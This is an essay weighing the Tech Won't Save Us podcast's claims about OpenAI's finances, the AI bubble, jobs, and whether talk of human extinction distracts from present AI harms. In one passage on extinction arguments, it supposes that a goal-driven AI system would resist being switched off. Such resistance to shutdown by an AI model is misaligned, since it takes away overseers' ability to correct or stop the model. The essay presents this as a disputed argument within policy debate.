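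The journalist Karl Bode discussed the investigation with Marx that month in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*. Bode complains that reporters repeat an executive's predictions without mentioning earlier ones that failed or asking an academic whether the new one is plausible. He thinks the same habit led the press to dismiss the 2023 board as cranks, and that *The New Yorker* has now vindicated the board. Many articles fit his description, but Hao and Charlie Warzel described the conflict inside OpenAI in *The Atlantic* two days after the firing, and most of what is known about OpenAI's losses comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and The Information. Bode grants that the big papers have excellent reporters but says they aren't the norm.

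### Altman's predictions about AGI

Bode told Marx that Altman has consistently lied about everything, but Altman's published predictions about AI have done better than that suggests. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, so the prediction can't be judged wrong yet. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". OpenAI has not yet built AGI by its own definition. He added that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Programmers did start handing work to agents in 2025, but the effect on most companies' output was hard to see.

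In June 2025, the same week as Hao's episode, Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". He was right, as OpenAI's mathematical results this autumn show.

Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Altman had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort" before OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. So it seems reasonable to distrust Altman's promises about OpenAI's own conduct, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the technology won't do what he says.

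### The losses and the bubble

On *Tech Won't Save Us* in March 2024, Ed Zitron asked what the public was getting for all the money. He made the detailed financial argument in his own newsletter. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published that July, he argued that to last more than two years OpenAI would have to raise more money than any startup in history, keep raising it, and find a breakthrough that made its models cheaper to run. Brian Merchant also made his case for a bubble outside the podcast, in *Wired* in October 2025. AI got the highest possible score on the test he used, which two economic historians, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, had drawn from earlier technologies. The criteria are how uncertain the business is, whether investors can bet on companies that do nothing else, how many investors are novices, and how good the story is.

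Zitron's two years ended in July 2026. He had identified the right conditions but underestimated OpenAI's ability to meet them. The company raised $122 billion in a single round early that year. Costs fell too. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of running a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT dropped 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That hasn't made OpenAI profitable, because it keeps training more expensive models, customers use more computing power on each task, and competition forces it to pass the savings on.

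OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Revenue had been $3.7 billion the year before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The operating loss, before counting the shares OpenAI gives its staff, grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, but it fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of sales.

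At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue, an informal projection from current sales, was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and 20% below target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that its enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter and that it was still "in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential.

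OpenAI can't afford to wait long. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's forecast for the year was $25 billion in February, and that it has committed to about $750 billion of computing capacity through 2030. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times the 2026 figure. Investors don't seem convinced, since OpenAI has cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, at a lower valuation, and still can't close it. The company says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the current rate.

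Zitron's point about dependence on new capital therefore holds for OpenAI, but less well for the industry as a whole. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in that quarter, $13.5 billion including staff shares, was bigger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. Anthropic went public in November in the largest offering ever, and on 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offering price. That doesn't rule out a bubble, because share prices are also high during a bubble.

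Marx's remark in January that the bubble hadn't popped is still true in December, but investors have become more nervous. AI stocks fell in October when OpenAI's annualized revenue turned out to be about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 4 December, after the news that growth had stalled, shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell 12% and those in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, though a Senate hearing the day before had also hurt Nvidia. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Fortune reported that Altman said in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety. The finances may have been another reason.

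Hao told Marx that companies under this much pressure to earn back their investment would turn to oil, gas and defense. Four days after *The Nation* posted the episode, the US Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with OpenAI. The prediction was right, though not difficult, since the company had lifted its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

### Jobs

On the podcast in September 2025, Merchant argued that bosses use AI to cut jobs and make the remaining ones worse, whether or not the tools are any good. Hao had made a similar argument in June. She said that when factories automated, the entry-level jobs went first, and the new jobs were either more skilled or less skilled. Existing workers could move up, while newcomers were stuck at the bottom. As an example of a company that moved too fast, she cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced customer service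 workers with AI and then had to hire people again. That account is a little oversimplified, because Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left, and it kept the chatbot.

The jobs argument is in tension with the bubble argument. If employers can replace many workers with AI, they will pay a lot for it, so the companies selling it have a business. If the tools are useless, employers who cut staff to buy them should regret it fairly soon. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, which suggests Merchant's worry about jobs deserves more attention than Zitron's doubts about demand.

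The evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the rest since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. That October, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, because young programmers and customer service workers are too small a group to move the national figures. They are also the people Hao expected to lose out first.

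## Does talk of human extinction distract from present harms and serve the industry?

Marx and his guests argue that warnings of human extinction mostly help the companies that issue them. No single episode sets out the whole argument, but four of them between them supply its premises:

1. Claims about extinction are speculative. Gebru told Marx in January 2023 that the people building AGI expect a god if they get it right and a devil if they get it wrong. They call it the one existential risk to humanity and build it anyway, which left her "lost".
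2. The claims take attention from present harms. In Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres complained that neither the people who fear AGI nor those who want it sooner had much to say about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. To them, Torres said, such harms are minnows beside whales.
3. The claims make the product look powerful. Bender discussed the industry's language and Musk's call for a pause in April 2023, and the Tech Won't Save Us notes say that the industry "uses language to trick us" into accepting its story about technology. An executive who warns that the next model could end the world is also advertising the model.
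4. The claims steer regulation toward rules that suit large firms. Gebru and Marx went over how AI companies had shaped regulation in their January 2024 episode.

Whittaker has made a harsher version of the argument elsewhere. In June 2023 she called the warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. That month she told *The Guardian* that the people issuing the warnings could pause AI themselves if they wanted to. At the *Washington Post*'s Futurist Summit, she said Congress had gone more than 20 years without passing a federal privacy law while tech companies spent billions of dollars on lobbying.

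### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda and take all the jobs, and whether they should build minds that might replace humans. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were all real problems, but not in the way the letter implied.

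The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, whose authors objected within days. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. It agrees with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but says they are overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation, one of the biggest, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

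The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and listed laws they had supported to combat these harms. They said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

The letter fits poorly with the claim that extinction talk serves the industry, because the pause it called for would have stopped OpenAI's work on its next product. Altman didn't sign it. Musk did, but he was setting up a rival lab, xAI, that same month, so a pause might have suited him. The objection about hype is stronger, because the letter took the arrival of "powerful digital minds" for granted. None of the labs paused, but this was good publicity for them either way.

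Altman preferred other remedies. On 16 May he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licenses. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed too. Unlike the statement, licensing would place some burden on the signatories, but a company with OpenAI's money and lawyers can get a license more easily than a new competitor can.

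In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he didn't invent the danger to promote ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether he believed it, because Hao found that he tells each camp what it wants to hear. Three months after the post, he proposed an AI lab to Musk, who had been warning about the same thing.

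### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

That June, Perrigo (2023) published the reporting on regulation that Marx's guests cite most readily. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* used documents about OpenAI's contacts with EU officials to show that the company had worked to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In 2022 OpenAI had told European officials that general-purpose systems should not count as "high-risk", a label that brings strict legal duties. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (2023), several of OpenAI's proposed amendments were included in the text.

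This is a good reason to distrust Altman's public enthusiasm for regulation. But OpenAI got its amendments by arguing that its models were ordinary tools that became risky only in certain uses, not by frightening anyone. Its argument was close to the opposite of what Altman told the Senate. A company that wants weaker rules can simply say its product is safe, as tobacco companies did.

The Act turned out stricter on general-purpose models than Gebru had feared. Its rules for their developers have applied since August 2025, with extra rules for the largest models. If a developer trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide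 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

She was more accurate about who pays for the damage. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue, and the Future of Life Institute was among its supporters, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised directive on defective products, which now covers software, applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, but it doesn't help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system. The Act's rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing would do more for that person, and Gebru and Bender want regulators to deal with those harms first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, but it cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, not the risk of extinction.

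### Where the fear comes from

Torres and Gebru explain warnings of human extinction by tracing the people who give them to a group of related movements, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings with technology, and the Extropians were their first organized movement. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to change everything very quickly, while cosmists want to spread through space and remake it. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

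Torres told Marx that these movements grew out of one another over about 30 years, often with the same members. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later made the best-known arguments that AI could kill everyone, exchanged ideas on the Extropians' mailing list with Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI. In this tradition, an existential risk is anything that would stop humanity from reaching a vast and technologically perfect future. Torres therefore sees the quarrel between the people who fear AGI and the accelerationists as a dispute within one tradition, with both sides much closer to each other than to Bender and Gebru.

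The history explains why a group of people in California wanted to build AGI and why so many of them also feared it, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Chemistry, for example, came partly out of alchemy. Origins do matter when someone asks us to take their word for something, because agreement among people who learned a fear from each other is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number who reached it separately. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, came to the fear late in careers spent building neural networks.

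Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the idea helps outsiders see what the two sides in Silicon Valley have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody within 30 years has enough reason for alarm in the eight billion people alive now, without counting trillions of unborn people. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is quite close to Yudkowsky's policy position.

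The remaining charge is that the danger is speculative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two ways in which AI might cause extinction. In one, people misuse it, for example to make a biological weapon. This doesn't require a godlike AI. In 2022 researchers reported that a program for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with ours. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off, so such a system would have a reason to resist us, and if it were much more capable than we are, it might succeed. Each step of that argument can be disputed, and nobody can test it by experiment, so it is fair to call this second danger speculative, but a speculative danger can still be likely. In January 2023 it was easier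 to put off worrying about it because AGI seemed so remote. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that harder.

### Testing the distraction claim

Researchers can measure, at least in part, whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They showed some participants five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind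 of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people still thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms, and their concern about those harms didn't consistently fall. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and they did not find the effect when they looked again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people.

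This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightened readers forget about everything else. It is much weaker evidence against the version that Whittaker and Gebru care about, because participants answered straight after reading five headlines, not after a year of them. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor has one front page and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

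The evidence that talk of extinction distracted institutions is mixed. Britain is the critics' best example. Marx complained to Torres that its government was preparing rules for the far future while the deputy prime minister promised an AI "hit squad" to shrink the public sector. At the AI summit Britain held in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Critics also continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million in August 2023, and that November ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million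 for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude from similar examples that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear does. They also note that California governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so they aren't neutral, but their examples are easy to check. They concede there could be some trade-offs.

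Campaigners who fear extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that people worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Who wants regulation, and who fights it

*Views on AI aren't binary*, a paper from December 2023, lists several ways talk of extinction could benefit AI companies. It could bring them better publicity, more investment and a say when governments write the rules. It could also let them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance today. If this is right, we should expect AI companies to welcome, or at least tolerate, laws against catastrophic risk.

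AI companies have mostly fought laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on severe AI risks. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much to defeat people whose warnings served as marketing for them. In the 2026 midterms, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favor safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami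 means for AI policy* (November 2026).

A critic can reply that executives can consistently like warnings, which make their product look important and require nothing of them, and dislike laws. That is a fair account of Altman in 2023, but it explains less of what happened in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, then proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess their risks and let outsiders test their models, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait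 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gebru and Sacks make much the same accusation, though she wants more rules for companies and he wants fewer. In the usual account of capture, big firms support paperwork that only they can afford. That account doesn't fit Amodei's plan well, because the plan would slow down frontier labs, including Anthropic, and the wait would affect whichever lab was ahead.

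Regulatory capture is more plausible in the details of legislation, where Anthropic's record is less flattering. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no license, that the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode resembles OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, where the company's public statements were also stronger than the text it sought in private. But safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill already in Congress, so people who fear extinction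 and companies that profit from AI are evidently not one bloc, even if some of those people work for the companies.

### Rules for both

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that one set of rules can deal with both present harms and existential risks. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that regulators have to handle both anyway, and will do it better if they handle them together. Some of the critics' allies agree. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had signed a statement on AI harms with Gebru, cites a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both "warrant urgent attention". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that AGI gets too much attention when existing models already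 need governing.

Outside testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help against both biased models and dangerous ones, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists harmful bias alongside chemical weapons and models that copy themselves. But laws on catastrophic risk can miss some present harms. In *Scientific American* in August 2023, Bender and Hanna gave wrongful arrests as an example of what AI was already doing. The face recognition systems behind such arrests are far too small to reach the computing thresholds in those laws. When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he said it overlooked smaller, specialized models. A legislature could therefore pass everything in Amodei's plan without stopping the police from using faulty face recognition software.

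Bender and Hanna (2026) still reject the alliance. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, they discuss a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said progressives were falling for the idea that the enemy of an enemy is a friend, and that effective altruists were helping this along by putting money into think tanks and congressional primaries. All three repeated the accountability argument, objecting that talk of losing control to AI moves the blame from the people who build and deploy it to the machine.

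Their worry about money is reasonable, and no survey experiment can settle it. But Sanders is a poor example of distraction. Maréchal had attended his press conference with union leaders a few weeks earlier and thought it was "really on point" about what AI was doing to workers. Bender also recalled that the Senate had devoted one of its nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 entirely to extinction, which left eight for other subjects. And a law that lets the government stop a company from training a dangerous model holds the model's builders responsible. Bender half admitted this when she said one of the panelists sounded as if he was "placing some accountability with the tech companies".
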